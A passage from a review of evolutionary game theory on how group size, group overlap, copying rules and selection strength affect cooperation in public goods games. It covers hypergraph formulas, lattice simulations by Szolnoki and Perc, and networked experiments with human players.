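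One population ranks above another in their "containment order" if it favours cooperation in every game where the other does, and possibly in more. The first population ranks higher if the differences between its scaled coefficients and the second's, taken in order from j = 0, change sign exactly once, from negative to positive. For the graph with three neighbours minus random groups, the differences are −0.20, −0.03, 0.17 and 0.06, so the graph ranks higher.

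Peña, Wu and Traulsen prove that, under death-birth updating, a ring ranks above a well-mixed population of the same size for any number of players. Peña, Wu and colleagues ran the same test numerically on large regular graphs with 3 to 100 neighbours, and the graph always ranked higher. Even so, whether structure helps cooperation in a game of this type can depend on the question being asked, as the all-or-nothing game shows.

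At r = 1.1, groups of six on a graph can't sustain cooperation, while random groups can if 98 per cent of the population cooperates. The graph still ranks higher because the ranking compares a lone cooperator's chance of taking over the population with a lone defector's. At r = 1.1 the defector is more likely to take over in both populations, and the cooperator is more likely to only when r is above 5.63 on the graph or above 6 in random groups. The ranking doesn't measure whether a population that already cooperates will continue to do so.

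The update rule also matters. Under pairwise comparison, the same test gives a critical r of 6.75 for the all-or-nothing game on the graph. Neighbour groups then do worse than random groups even by the measure used for the ranking, whereas the two were equal in the linear game.

Some populations can't be ranked this way. If the differences between their coefficients change sign twice, each population favours cooperation in some games where the other doesn't. Peña, Wu and Traulsen compare a ring of 1,000 individuals with a population of ten groups that each grow to 100 members and occasionally split. The ring ranks higher for some numbers of players, but for others neither population ranks above the other.

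For such cases they propose a "volume order", which ranks populations by the share of all possible games with payoffs between 0 and 1 in which they favour cooperation. Large well-mixed populations favour cooperation in 60 per cent of two-player games, and the share falls towards 50 per cent as the number of players grows. The ranking weights all combinations of payoffs equally, including many games in which a player loses nothing by cooperating, so a population could rank higher because of games that pose no dilemma or never occur in nature.

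Neither order can show whether larger groups favour cooperation. Both compare only populations that play the same game with the same number of players, and a game for five players has different payoffs from a game for nine.

### When neighbours know one another

The coefficients for graphs with three or more neighbours come from the approximation that ignores loops, which underestimated the benefit that volunteers need on rings and lattices. In the same simulations by Peña, Wu and colleagues, with populations of 100 and ten million runs per setting, volunteers on rings and lattices with six or more neighbours needed a higher benefit than in random groups, although the approximation had predicted that they would need a lower one.

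Since the all-or-nothing game has the same gains from flipping as the volunteer's dilemma, the result also holds for it. Loops must therefore reduce the chance that all of a player's co-players are of its own kind to below 1/d, its value in random groups. But the average number of such co-players on a large lattice is d/2, as on a graph without triangles, so the linear game that counts only a player's own group has a critical r of d/2 on both. Triangles can thus hinder cooperation in games that depend on the most extreme groups without affecting this linear game.

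Wang and Su found that triangles help cooperation even in the linear game under death-birth updating when payoffs from all groups count. A lattice can therefore be good for cooperation in one public goods game and bad for it in another, even if the players, neighbours and update rule are the same.

Mikkelsen and Bach also found that local links harm cooperation. They simulated 300 players, each with a probability of cooperating, who took part in the groups that they and their neighbours organised. A player raised its probability if the cooperators it had met earned more than the defectors, and lowered it if they earned less. A group needed M cooperators to give each member a benefit v, and every cooperator bore the same cost c.

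With random groups of seven and M = 2, cooperation can persist if c is below 40 per cent of v. Most networks lowered the highest cost at which cooperation survived, and this limit was lowest when all links were as local as possible. Random regular networks came closest to the limit for random groups. The lower limits on networks fit Mikkelsen and Bach's idea that players on networks behave as if they belonged to a much smaller well-mixed population, since small well-mixed populations also lost cooperation at a lower cost.

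Their players don't copy neighbours' strategies, so their model lacks the process that places cooperators next to cooperators in the other models. This may be why structure did more harm in their simulations than expected from the coefficients. But rings and lattices also did worse than random groups in the simulations of the volunteer's dilemma, where players did copy their neighbours, so the difference in learning can't be the whole explanation.

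## Telling group size apart from the number of groups

With neighbour groups, the number of games per player g always equals the group size d. On graphs without triangles, the critical r under death-birth updating rises from 0.60d in groups of three to 0.93d in groups of 25, but we can't tell from this comparison whether the larger groups or the extra games cause the rise. To find out, we need a model in which d and g vary separately.

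### Groups that links can't describe

Neighbour groups also represent many real groups poorly. Perc and colleagues imagine six people working in four groups, where one person works with all the others. If we keep only the links between people who work together and form a neighbour group around each person, we get six groups of 6, 4, 4, 3, 3 and 2 people, although none of the original groups had more than three.

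Wei, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation in Public Goods Games over Uniform Random Hypergraphs with Game Transitions*, object that neighbour groups put people with no tie to each other in the same game, where they affect each other's payoffs. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff-Driven Coevolution and Oscillatory Dynamics in Hypergraph*, add that not everyone organises a group, so there is no reason to expect as many groups as people. Peña and Rochat give the example of scientific papers, where the number of papers per author has a long tail of very prolific authors, while the number of authors per paper generally tails off much faster. Neighbour groups force the number of groups per person and the number of people per group to have the same distribution.

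A hypergraph avoids these problems by listing the groups directly. A hyperedge is a link that can join any number of individuals instead of only two, and each hyperedge is a group that plays one game. If every individual belongs to g groups of d members, N individuals form Ng/d groups.

Suppose 100 people stand in ten rows of ten, and each row and each column plays a game. Everyone then belongs to two groups of ten. Adding ten more groups, each with one person from every row and every column, raises the number of groups per person, g, to 3 and leaves the group size, d, at 10. Players usually copy anyone they share a group with.

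### The critical r on a hypergraph

*Hyperedge approximation for stochastic processes on higher-order networks* derives the critical r for large populations by tracking the mix of strategies in whole groups, where pair approximation tracks only pairs. Players use death-birth updating. When an individual dies, its co-players compete for the place in proportion to their fitness and to the number of groups they shared with it. Each further contribution is worth δ times the one before. Selection favours a lone cooperator if r exceeds

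r* = 6g² / [(g + 1)(g(δ + 2) + δ − 1)] for d = 2,

r* = 36g²(2g − 1) / [(g + 1)(δ²(4g² + 3) + δ(8g² − 6) + 3(2g − 1)²)] for d = 3.

In the linear game, δ = 1. The last bracket for pairs is then 3g, which leaves r* = 2g/(g + 1). For groups of three, the last bracket adds up to 12g(2g − 1), which leaves r* = 3g/(g + 1). Both are cases of

r* = dg/(g + 1).

The random-walk method that gives d²/(d + 2) for neighbour groups gives this formula for every d. At each step, the walk now picks one of the player's groups at random, then one of its co-players in that group. Let q_n be the chance that the player reached after n steps cooperates. That player's payoff over its g games is

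U_n = (rc/d) · g · [q_n + (d − 1)q_(n+1)] − gc · q_n,

because each game contains the player and d − 1 co-players, who are one step further on. Cooperators increase if U_0 > U_2. As before, each q_n falls in proportion to T_n, the average time since the two lines of descent met, so the condition is

(r/d)[(T_2 − T_0) + (d − 1)(T_3 − T_1)] > T_2 − T_0.

In a large population, T_0 is 0, T_1 and T_2 are N, and T_3 is N(1 + p_2), where p_2 is the chance that a two-step walk returns to its start. This gives

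r* = d / [1 + (d − 1)p_2].

If no two groups share more than one member, a player has g(d − 1) different co-players. The second step of a random walk then returns to the start with probability 1/[g(d − 1)], so r* = d/(1 + 1/g) = dg/(g + 1). Every group of three contains a triangle, but triangles don't affect the condition, which involves only walks of up to two steps.

Guo, Meng and Li (2025), in *Evolutionary game dynamics for higher-order interactions*, derive the formula by pair approximation and also give a simpler explanation. Suppose a cooperator and a defector compete for an empty place. Not counting the individual who died, the cooperator has on average one more cooperating co-player than the defector. The cooperator receives g shares of rc/d from its own contributions and one extra share from this additional co-player. These g + 1 shares must be worth more than the cost gc.

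### Two separate effects

| Group size d | g = 2 | g = 3 | g = 5 | g = 10 | Very large g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.50 | 1.67 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 2.25 | 2.50 | 2.73 | 3 |
| 5 | 3.33 | 3.75 | 4.17 | 4.55 | 5 |
| 10 | 6.67 | 7.50 | 8.33 | 9.09 | 10 |

If we double d and keep g the same, r* doubles. If we double g and keep d the same, r* rises much less and never exceeds d, which is its value for random groups.

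The condition for cooperation is equivalent to r/d > g/(g + 1), whose right side doesn't contain d. Group size therefore has no effect in a large population if the return per contribution, r/d, stays fixed, just as with random groups. At r/d = 0.8, selection favours cooperation when everyone belongs to three groups and opposes it when everyone belongs to five, whether the groups have three members or thirty. Neighbour groups without triangles lose their advantage over random groups as they grow because each player joins more of them.

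The group size d drops out because of how strategies are arranged. According to *Hyperedge approximation*, a cooperator has on average 1/(g − 1) more cooperating co-players in each of its groups than a defector, whatever the group size. When each player belongs to three groups of three (g = 3, d = 3) and half the population cooperates, both of a cooperator's co-players in a group cooperate 44 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent for a defector and 25 per cent in random groups. With g = 3, the average difference is 0.5 cooperating co-players, even in groups of thirty.

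In small populations, group size matters even at fixed r/d. Guo and colleagues' formula for groups that share at most one member is

r* = dg(N − 2) / [N(g + 1) − 2dg].

With N = 100 and g = 3, r must exceed 0.79d in groups of five and 0.86d in groups of ten.

Group size can also matter when returns are nonlinear. With three groups per player and δ = 1.5, pairs need an r of 1.23 and groups of three need 1.55. By the formulas in *Hyperedge approximation*, this order reverses when δ passes about 2.2, or 2.3 with very many groups per player, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that groups of three need a higher r than pairs at any δ. Synergy that strong is probably rare, but the reversal agrees with the results for random groups, where large groups can do better if each contribution raises the value of the next one enough.

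### The donation game

In the d-player donation game, a cooperator pays c in each game and gives b to each of its d − 1 co-players. *Hyperedge approximation* shows that selection favours cooperation if

b/c > g,

for every group size. The one extra cooperating co-player is worth b, and the cooperator pays gc.

The public goods formula follows from this rule. A contribution gives each co-player rc/d and costs the contributor c − rc/d, after subtracting the contributor's own share of the return. Substituting these into the rule gives rc/d > g(c − rc/d), or r > dg/(g + 1).

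With groups of five, the critical r in the public goods game rises from 3.33 to 4.55 as the number of groups, g, increases from 2 to 10, and it can't exceed 5. Over the same range, the critical b/c in the donation game rises from 2 to 10 and has no limit, because a donor never recovers any of its cost.

In the donation game, group size does not affect whether cooperation is favoured if each co-player receives a fixed benefit. If the co-players instead split a fixed total, as in the N-person prisoner's dilemma that experimenters use, the total must exceed g(d − 1)c for cooperation to be favoured. With three groups per player, this threshold is 6c in groups of three and 12c in groups of five.

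### When groups overlap

With three groups of three per player, separate groups need r above 2.25, but the neighbour groups of a ring need only 1.8. The two models differ in two ways. On the ring, a player shares two groups with each immediate neighbour, and it copies only those neighbours, although it also plays with individuals two places away. The general formula, with p_2 left in, lets us change one thing at a time:

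| Neighbour groups on | d and g | Separate groups | Overlapping groups, copying any co-player | Overlapping groups, copying only neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 3 | 2.25 | 1.93 | 1.80 |
| Square lattice | 5 | 4.17 | 3.68 | 3.57 |
| Square lattice, 8 neighbours | 9 | 8.10 | 6.28 | 5.79 |
| Square lattice, 24 neighbours | 25 | 24.04 | 17.36 | 16.03 |

Most of the difference comes from overlap between groups, which means that a player meets some co-players in several games. A two-step walk is then more likely to return to its start, which raises p_2 and lowers r*. A cooperator's contributions also go more often to the co-players most likely to share its strategy.

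Guo and colleagues vary the overlap between groups. They place 100 individuals in a circle, assign each to four groups of four, and compare four arrangements of these groups. When each group consists of four individuals in a row, adjacent groups share three members and r* is 2.61. It rises to 2.93 and 3.13 in two intermediate arrangements, and to 3.35 when no two groups share more than one member. Swapping memberships at random raises r* in the three arrangements with more overlap and lowers it in the fourth, where swaps can only add overlap.

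Overlap has a limited effect on r*, though. The probability that a player steps to any particular co-player is at most 1/(d − 1), so p_2 can't exceed that value. In a large population where everyone is in the same position, r* must therefore lie between d/2 and dg/(g + 1). A tenfold increase in group size thus requires a much higher r, however the groups overlap.

Guo and colleagues also compare groups on a hypergraph with neighbour groups on the network that links everyone who shares a group, and find that cooperation always needs a lower r on the hypergraph. Group size explains much of this difference. If each player belongs to four groups of four that share no other members, everyone has 12 co-players, so the neighbour groups have 13 members. In a large population, cooperation then needs r above 9.9 in the neighbour groups, compared with 3.2 in the groups of four. Relative to group size,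 the threshold is slightly lower for the neighbour groups, at 0.76 times the group size compared with 0.80 times for the groups of four.

### Whom players copy

In *A unified framework for imitation dynamics on higher-order networks* (2026), Lin, Yang and colleagues vary the copying rule and keep the groups fixed. A player samples some of its groups, looks at the same number of co-players in each, and copies one of them with probability proportional to fitness. For the linear game, the rule's effect depends only on the chance that two sampled co-players come from different groups.

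Co-players from the same group play together, so each benefits from what the other contributes. If a player samples only one group, cooperators therefore compete with people they help, as in pairwise comparison, and r* is d. Sampling one co-player from each of several groups avoids this, and gives

r* = d[(g − 1)(d − 1) + 1] / [g(d − 1) + 1].

Looking at every co-player, as in death-birth updating, falls between the two. Lin and colleagues prove that more diverse sampling favours cooperation in every social dilemma they consider, and they find the same in simulations on hypergraphs with unequal groups.

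Wang, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of cooperation promoted by higher-order strategy updates*, let players choose between groups by how well each group does. Under one rule, a player picks a group in proportion to the average fitness of its members and then copies a random member. In a large population with separate groups, their result becomes

r* = dg/(d + g − 1).

We can check this by adding up a contributor's effect on the total payoff of one of its groups. Its contribution to that group gives the members rc between them. The contributor also gets back (g − 1)rc/d from its contributions to its other groups, and it contributes gc in total. The net effect is positive if r exceeds the formula's value.

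With three separate groups per player, the critical r under the four rules is:

| Group size d | Co-players from one group | All co-players (death-birth) | One co-player from each of several groups | A group by its fitness, then a random member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.25 | 2.14 | 1.80 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.75 | 3.46 | 2.14 |
| 10 | 10 | 7.50 | 6.79 | 2.50 |
| 20 | 20 | 15.00 | 13.45 | 2.73 |

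Larger groups need a higher r under every rule, but the size of the increase differs greatly between rules. When players choose between groups, r* never exceeds g, because almost the whole benefit of a contribution counts in the contributor's favour. Larger groups therefore make cooperation much easier at fixed r/d. Wang and colleagues hold r/d fixed throughout, so they report that large groups promote cooperation under this rule. The rule is demanding because players must be able to compare the average success of whole groups and then ignore differences within the one they choose.

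Overlap also has a stronger effect when players choose between groups. For groups of four in a row with four groups per player, r* falls from 2.29 without overlap to 1.45 with it. Under pairwise comparison, by contrast, Wang and colleagues' condition has no overlap term when all groups are the same size and all players belong to the same number of groups, and r* is d(N − 1)/(N − d), as for random groups.

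Copying can also depend on how many group members hold a strategy, but not in pairs, where a player sees only one other member. *Hyperedge approximation* includes a weak tendency to conform, of strength λ. For groups of three with g = 3 and c = 1, this tendency raises r* from 2.25 to about 2.25 + 0.10λ. The increase occurs because conformity hurts rare strategies, such as that of a lone cooperator.

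### Pairs and larger groups in one population

Real people take part in groups of several sizes. *Emergence of cooperation in nonlinear higher-order public goods games* models a population that plays a share θ of its games in threes and the rest in pairs. With random groups, cooperators can invade a population of defectors if

r > 6/(3 − θ).

The threshold rises from 2 when all games are in pairs to 3 when all are in threes. It doesn't depend on synergy or discounting, because a rare cooperator makes only the first contribution to each pool. The threshold depends on the average of 1/d over the games a player takes part in, as it does with variable group sizes under random sampling.

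Once cooperators are common, games of different sizes can favour different strategies. Suppose a tenth of the games are in threes, with strong synergy (δ = 3), while contributions in pairs are discounted (δ = 0.5). At r = 2.1, the model's equation gives a stable mixture with 9 per cent cooperators and a barrier at 60 per cent, above which cooperators take over. Discounting in pairs keeps the share of cooperators in the mixture low, but if cooperation becomes common, the games in threes favour it. Groups of a single size can't produce this combination if each further contribution changes in value by the same factor.

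The same work places 2,400 players on a hypergraph where everyone belongs to six pairs and two groups of three. Players use pairwise comparison, and the outcome is close to that for random groups, in line with the condition r > d for groups of one size. When some players belong to far more groups than others, cooperation starts at a lower r, particularly if the first cooperators are the best-connected players.

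In *Drivers of cooperation in social dilemmas on higher-order networks*, Sadekar, Civilini and colleagues (2025) model 1,500 players who each belong to four pairs and two groups of three. Players take part in a prisoner's dilemma in each, with one strategy for pairs and another for groups of three. A parameter sets how many of the pairs consist of people who also meet in a group of three, and cooperation was higher when more pairs overlapped in this way. Overlap would make no difference under pairwise comparison with weak selection and linear payoffs. In this model, however, payoffs have a larger effect on copying, the three-player game is not linear, and players can carry a strategy over from one kind of game to the other. Any of these differences could explain the result.

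### Linking separate groups

If the groups in a population share no members, each group is a population of its own, and no r is high enough for cooperation. Guo and colleagues compare two ways of connecting such groups. Either one individual belongs to all of them, or one member of each also joins an additional group, which plays its own public goods game.

When the separate groups are pairs, connecting them through one shared individual turns the population into a star. As with neighbour groups on a star, cooperation spreads only if a leaf recovers its own contributions. Each leaf makes only one contribution, to its pair, so r must exceed 2 however many pairs there are. Connecting the pairs with an additional group always requires a lower r. With groups of ten, an additional group requires a lower r than a shared individual when there are fewer than about ten groups, and a higher r when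 there are more. With groups of 1,000, the two methods require almost the same r.

Guo and colleagues take this as evidence that links between whole groups can make large-scale cooperation possible. The advantage fades as the number of groups grows, probably because the connecting group has one member for each group it joins, so it grows with the number of groups and each member's share of its pool shrinks.

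### When groups change

In all these models, g and d stay fixed while strategies spread. In Yao and colleagues' model, payoffs instead determine how many groups a player can join. The model starts with 1,000 players and 300 groups of three. Successful players join more groups, preferring those with high payoffs, while unsuccessful players leave groups. A group that has contained only defectors for long enough dissolves and re-forms with new members. Group sizes change too, as players join and leave.

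Cooperation lasted only if players adjusted their memberships at a moderate pace. When they adjusted too fast, defectors kept reaching the cooperators' groups and breaking them up. When they adjusted too slowly, cooperators had too few groups to expand into. In some cases cooperation repeatedly rose and collapsed. A higher r didn't always help, since it also let successful defectors join more groups.

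The value of the game can also change. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026), each group on a hypergraph has an environment that deteriorates as more members defect and recovers only when everyone cooperates. Group size is critical to whether cooperation is stable, even though players learn from their own rewards instead of copying one another. If each member independently cooperates 90 per cent of the time, everyone cooperates in 73 per cent of rounds in a group of three, but in only 35 per cent in a group of ten.

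## Large groups on lattices and networks when payoffs weigh heavily

Most of the critical values so far assume weak selection, where players are only slightly more likely to copy a neighbour who earns more. Physicists who simulate public goods games on lattices usually let payoffs decide most of the copying, run the simulation for a long time, and measure the share of players who still cooperate. In their results, larger groups can let cooperators survive at a much smaller return per contribution, r/d, whereas under weak selection the critical r/d mostly stays the same or rises as groups grow.

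### The same graph with less noise

In pairwise comparison, physicists often replace the strength of selection w with its inverse, 1/w, which they call the noise. When the noise is very large, payoffs hardly matter. When it is zero, a player copies its chosen neighbour if and only if that neighbour earns more.

Takiguchi and Nemoto (2026), in *Approximate master equations for the spatial public goods game*, varied only the noise. They simulated 100,000 players on a random graph where each player has four neighbours, and counted only the payoff a player gets from the game it organises. With very large noise, cooperators take over if r is above 5 and disappear if it is below, which is the weak-selection result r* = d for pairwise comparison. As the noise falls to zero, the r at which cooperators start to survive drops from 5 to 2.5.

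The value 2.5 comes from counting neighbours. With c = 1, a cooperator with m cooperating neighbours earns r(m + 1)/5 − 1, and a defector with n cooperating neighbours earns rn/5. The cooperator earns more if r(m + 1 − n) > 5. Above r = 2.5, a cooperator with one more cooperating neighbour than the defector earns more. Below 2.5 it needs two more, and below 5/3 it can never earn more. Without noise, only the sign of the payoff difference matters, so the share of cooperators jumps at these values and stays constant between them.

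Removing the noise also helps defectors survive at high r. A lone defector among cooperators earns 0.8r from its own game, while its neighbours each earn 0.8r − 1 from theirs, so the defector earns more at any r. Two adjacent defectors earn less than their cooperating neighbours once r is above 5. Clusters of defectors therefore keep alternating between one member and two, wander over the graph, and merge when they meet. If players add up the payoffs from all their games, lone defectors lose this advantage once r is above d²/3, or 8.33 in groups of five.

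### Groups of up to 445 players

Szolnoki and Perc mainly studied group size in their simulations on the square lattice. A group consists of a player and everyone within a certain distance, and its size d ranged from 5 (the player and the four nearest neighbours) to 445 (a roughly circular neighbourhood). As with other neighbour groups, each player plays d games. The lattices had between 160,000 and 2.56 million players, and some runs lasted ten million rounds of copying.

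Players copy one another by pairwise comparison, with noise equal to 0.1 times d. Because they add up payoffs from d games, this is the same as noise of 0.1 when payoffs are averaged per game. A player who compares itself with another copies them with probability 73 per cent if the other earns 0.1 more per game, and 98 per cent if the other earns 0.4 more.

Szolnoki and Perc separated the range over which people play from the range over which they copy. A player could copy

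- only its four nearest neighbours;
- anyone in the group it organises;
- anyone in any of its groups, which reaches about twice as far.

When players collected payoffs from all their games, the r/d that cooperators needed to survive fell as groups grew, for all three copying ranges. There was no sign of it returning to 1, its value for random groups. It was lower when the copying range was narrower.

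The r needed for cooperators to survive rises with group size, although Szolnoki and Perc describe r as falling because they divide it by group size, d, throughout. In runs where players could copy anyone in their own group, defectors took over at r/d = 0.74 in groups of five and at r/d = 0.24 in groups of 301, values chosen to lie about equally far from the survival thresholds. These correspond to r = 3.7 and r = 72. Bigger groups therefore still need a more productive pool, but r increases only about 20-fold while group size increases 60-fold.

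An intermediate group size was best for cooperators when players earned only from the group they organised but could copy anyone in any of their groups. Above that size, cooperators needed a higher r/d, though never as high as the 0.915 they needed in the smallest groups.

### Why cooperators can hold a border

Szolnoki and Perc conclude that cooperation benefits when players earn from people they cannot copy. They note that earlier work on pairwise games found the reverse, with cooperators declining as the networks for playing and for copying became more different.

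Part of the advantage of large groups is visible on a straight border between a half of the lattice full of cooperators and a half full of defectors. A cooperator on the border and the defector facing it share most of their groups, but the cooperator is one column closer to the other cooperators. That column must be worth more than the cost of contributing. In groups of five, it is if r exceeds 2.27. The same count for larger round groups gives:

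| Group size d | Cooperator on the border earns more if r is above | r/d | r needed in random groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.27 | 0.45 | 5 |
| 45 | 6.9 | 0.15 | 45 |
| 301 | 18.0 | 0.06 | 301 |

The required r grows roughly as √d because a neighbourhood's width grows at that rate, so one column's share of the neighbourhood shrinks as 1/√d. In random groups, the required r grows in proportion to d.

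In groups of 301 at r = 72, a cooperator on a straight border earns about 3 more per game than the defector opposite. Defectors still win in the end at this r, so earning more along a straight border isn't enough for cooperators to win.

### The return of the defectors

In groups of five, the defectors' territory expands until the last cooperators disappear. In groups of 301 or 445, the cooperators advance first. Szolnoki and Perc started with cooperators and defectors in separate territories and averaged 50 runs on a lattice of 640,000 players, with copying from all groups, d = 445 and r/d = 0.6. Cooperators spread and nearly wiped out the defectors, but the few remaining defectors then multiplied and drove the cooperators to extinction. Earlier simulations had shown such a recovery from near extinction only for cooperators.

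The payoffs explain the reversal. At r/d = 0.6 and d = 445, r is 267. With c = 1, a cooperator that shares no group with any defector earns 266 per game. A single defector saves its contribution of 1 but receives 0.6 less from the pool in each game, so it earns 266.4. A cooperator that compares itself with this defector copies it with a probability of 98 per cent.

Two defectors far apart barely affect each other, and each still earns about 266.4, but two defectors side by side share about 95 per cent of their groups, so each earns about 265.8, less than a distant cooperator earns. Defectors therefore earn most when they are far apart. A wide copying range spreads them out, because a player near the edge of a defector's range can copy it while sharing almost no groups with it.

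If players copy only their nearest neighbours, every new defector appears next to an old one, so defectors form clumps. A clump lowers its own members' income more than that of the cooperators just outside. By a rough calculation that ignores noise, a clump in groups of 445 at r/d = 0.6 stops growing at around 40 members, because the cooperators at its edge then earn more than the defectors beside them. This fits the finding that cooperators survive at the lowest r/d when the copying range is narrowest.

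A lone defector outearns distant cooperators whenever r/d is below 1, whatever the group size, but it has less opportunity to use this advantage when groups are small. In groups of five, nobody shares a game with anyone more than two steps away, so even with the widest copying range, only players within two steps of a defector can copy it.

Cooperators can benefit from clustering when a group needs a minimum number of them. Perc and colleagues describe simulations on a square lattice with groups of 25 and r/d = 0.6, where contributions below this threshold are wasted. If two cooperators are enough, they gain nothing from clustering, and a moderate number of them persist among a majority of defectors. If 17 are needed, cooperators fail in most places, but they succeed where they are dense enough, and these patches expand until nearly everyone cooperates.

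### Surviving and taking over

With strong selection, cooperators and defectors often coexist, so there is one threshold above which some cooperators survive and a higher one above which defectors die out. Group size can move these thresholds in opposite directions. In 2009, Szolnoki and colleagues compared pairs with groups of five on the square lattice, letting players copy only their nearest neighbours in both cases. In groups of five, cooperators survived at a lower r/d than in pairs but needed a slightly higher r/d to eliminate defectors. Both differences held at almost every level of noise.

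Noise affected cooperation differently in pairs and in groups. On the square lattice, cooperators playing in pairs survived best with moderate noise, and the lattice did not help them when there was almost no noise or a great deal. In groups of five, less noise was always better for cooperators. The same difference appeared on the honeycomb lattice and on a random graph where each player had four neighbours. On the triangular lattice, where players already have many neighbours in common, less noise was better for cooperators both in pairs and in groups of seven.

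Recent simulations also show r rising while r/d falls. Miszczak (2025), in *Cooperation in public goods game on square lattices*, gave each player a fixed set of partners chosen at random from its nearest neighbours. Cooperators dominated above r = 3.5 when partners came from the nearest four, and above 4.75 when they came from the nearest eight. Dividing these values by the largest possible group, including the player (5 and 9), gives 0.70 and 0.53. These ratios are only a rough guide because group sizes varied between players.

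When players could choose partners from anywhere in the population, cooperation was harder to reach if each player chose more partners. Miszczak also let some players, called roaming agents, keep choosing new partners. If about a tenth of the population did this, cooperators needed a lower r than if nobody did. With 40 per cent, the benefit was smaller, and in some cases roaming was a disadvantage. These simulations used at most 4,096 players and mostly ran for about 2,000 rounds, far less than Szolnoki and Perc's, and could therefore have missed a slow recovery by either strategy.

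### Why weak-selection formulas give a different answer

*Hyperedge approximation for stochastic processes on higher-order networks* concludes that larger groups face a stronger dilemma, because cooperation needs a higher r in groups of three than in pairs, whereas Szolnoki and Perc conclude that large groups promote cooperation. The two disagree less than it seems, since the first compares groups by r and the second by r/d. At r = 3.7, cooperators would do no better in groups of 301 than in groups of five.

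The theory and the simulations still give different results. Under weak selection and pairwise comparison, the critical r/d is 1 in large populations whatever the group size. In the simulations, it falls well below 1 and keeps falling as groups grow. The simulations differ from the theory in at least four ways: the strength of selection, the copying range, the scaling of payoffs, and whether the critical value marks where cooperators survive or where they are favoured.

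Selection strength matters most. When Takiguchi and Nemoto changed only the noise, the r that cooperators needed to survive halved. The border calculation suggests why the effect should be larger in big groups. Under weak selection, the outcome depends on an average over the arrangements that random copying produces, but under strong selection cooperators can form and maintain arrangements that favour them.

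**The copying range** made a clear difference in Szolnoki and Perc's simulations, but it makes none under weak selection with pairwise comparison. We can see this by extending the method that traces strategies back to a common source. Let T(y) be the average time since two players' lines of descent met, where y is the displacement between the players. Going back one copying event moves one line by a random step e within the copying range, so the average of T(y + e) over all such steps is

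- T(y) − 1 if the players are different individuals;
- N − 1 if they are the same individual, for whom T is 0.

A cooperator's payoff minus the average payoff of the players it might copy is a sum of these changes, one for each share of a contribution. In a large population the change of N − 1 outweighs the others, and it applies only to the d shares that the cooperator gets back from its own contributions. Other players' contributions cancel out, so r* = d whether players copy their next-door neighbours or anyone within twenty steps, and whether groups have five members or 445. Playing with people who are not rivals therefore helps in these simulations only because payoffs weigh heavily.

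Under weak selection, changing the update rule rather than the range can affect cooperation. Wang and colleagues found that, on most hypergraphs of seven individuals, cooperation needed a lower r when players first chose a group than under ordinary copying.

The effect of payoff scaling is harder to judge because none of these studies varied the scaling of the noise separately in large groups. Szolnoki and Perc raise the noise in proportion to group size. With fixed noise, as in Miszczak's simulations, payoffs weigh more heavily in larger groups because each player adds up payoffs from more games, so changing the group size also changes the strength of selection.

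Scaling contributions has been shown to affect cooperation, but on irregular networks rather than lattices. Perc and colleagues describe simulations by Santos and colleagues on networks where a few players have very many neighbours. When each cooperator split one fixed contribution among its games, cooperation appeared at an r of about 0.3 times the average group size, less than half the value on lattices. A hub with 99 neighbours then puts only a hundredth of its contribution into each of its 100 games, which gives cooperating hubs an advantage. The network helped much less when cooperators contributed the full amount to every game.

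Takiguchi and Nemoto find no coexistence in the limit of large noise, so the lowest r at which cooperators survive is also the lowest at which they take over. With less noise the two thresholds differ, and the 2009 comparison of pairs with groups of five shows that larger groups can make it easier for cooperators to survive but harder for them to take over. The claim that large groups promote cooperation on lattices is therefore safest when it refers to survival at a given r/d.

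### Experiments with people on networks

In all these simulations, players copy others who earn more. Experiments are needed to test whether people on a network behave this way, and whether the network then raises their contributions.

Suri and Watts (2011), in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, recruited players from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Twenty-four people at a time played ten rounds on a network in which each had five neighbours. In each round, a player received 10 points and chose how many to contribute. Each point contributed gave 0.4 points to the contributor and to each neighbour, so d was 6 and r was 2.4. Each player earned from a single pool of their own and their neighbours' contributions.

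The five networks ranged from four separate groups of six, where all of a player's neighbours were neighbours of one another, to a random graph where hardly any were. Suri and Watts expected that in tightly knit networks, people who cooperate when others do would reinforce one another's cooperation. In 23 sessions without manipulation, average contributions declined along nearly the same path on every network. The largest difference in any round was not statistically significant (p = 0.17). With three to eight sessions per network, the experiment could have missed a small effect.

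To find out why, Suri and Watts ran 30 sessions in which a computer secretly played four of the 24 positions and always contributed either everything or nothing. People contributed more when the computer players contributed everything and less when they contributed nothing, but this response was no larger in the tightly knit networks. Links between two neighbours of a computer player made their contributions more alike but did not raise them, because people copied low contributions as readily as high ones.

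In 20 further sessions, Suri and Watts placed the generous computer players next to each other in pairs. People with two of them as neighbours contributed less than people with only one had in the earlier sessions, which suggests that some were free-riding. People two steps away contributed slightly less than people in the same positions had without any computer players, so generosity did not spread past direct neighbours.

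The theory of cooperation on graphs predicts no cooperation at r = 2.4 on any of these networks, so these results do not refute it. When players earn only from their own neighbourhood, the weak-selection condition for cooperation doesn't depend on triangles. For 24 players with five neighbours each on a connected network, it requires r above roughly 3.7 even under death-birth updating, the more favourable of the two main rules. The experiment is a better test of the idea that clusters of conditional cooperators support one another, and its results contradict that idea.

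The players also saw their neighbours' contributions but not their neighbours' earnings, which depended on people further away, so they couldn't have copied the most successful neighbour.

Shi, Romić and colleagues (2020), in *Freedom of choice adds value to public goods*, used the same neighbour groups as most of the simulations and counted payoffs from all of a player's games. They ran 12 sessions with 596 students in Kunming, China, on three networks: a square lattice of 49 players, a random graph where each player had four neighbours, and a random graph where half the players had three neighbours and half had five. Participants had to divide their contribution equally among their games in half of the sessions, and could choose how much to put into each game in the other half.

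On every network, about 50 per cent of players contributed with equal division, and more than 80 per cent contributed when they could choose, starting from the first round. With equal division, participation fell over time on the lattice, rose on the random graph where each player had four neighbours, and stayed level on the mixed one. But there were only two sessions of each kind, and they varied considerably. Shi and colleagues also point out that earlier large experiments on the prisoner's dilemma found similar cooperation on regular and irregular networks, contrary to the theory.

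People again responded to what their neighbours did. With equal division, 30 to 40 per cent contributed after a round in which none of their neighbours had, compared with about 60 per cent after a round in which four had. When players could choose the division, both figures were about 20 points higher. Letting players withhold money from an unproductive group raised contributions much more than any change of network did.

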